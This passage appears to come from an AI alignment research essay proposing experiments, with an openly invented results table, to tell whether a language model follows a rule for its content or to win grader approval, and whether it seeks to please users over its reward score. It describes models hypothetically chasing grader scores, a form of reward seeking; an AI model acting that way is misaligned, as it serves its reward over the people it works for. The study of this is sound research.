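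The table shows how often each copy might follow the rule. The figures are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| What moves the model | Reasons, graders approve | Reasons, graders disapprove | No reasons, graders approve | No reasons, graders disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Approval | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Content, but only with approval | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

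The understanding view predicts the first row, the belonging view predicts the second if a score can count as approval, and the two-step view predicts the third.

A model may take the grader's preference as a sign of what users want, or of what is right, and so follow it because of its content. Højmark and colleagues had this problem in early trials, and Cohen's party labels raised it too. The documents could avoid it by explaining that the graders' preference came from a clerical error that everyone regrets. Researchers would also have to check that each copy remembers the reasons it was given, because a copy that has forgotten them can't show whether reasons work. They could then add a few contrary examples, as Baines and colleagues did, to see how easily each copy drops the preference.

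A further pair of copies could separate users' approval from the grader's score: users would be delighted by fairness while the grader ignored it, or the reverse. A model that followed the delighted users even when this lowered its score would be the first in this line of research to show something like a wish to please people. Running the test on versions saved before and after reward training would show whether training had created or weakened that wish.
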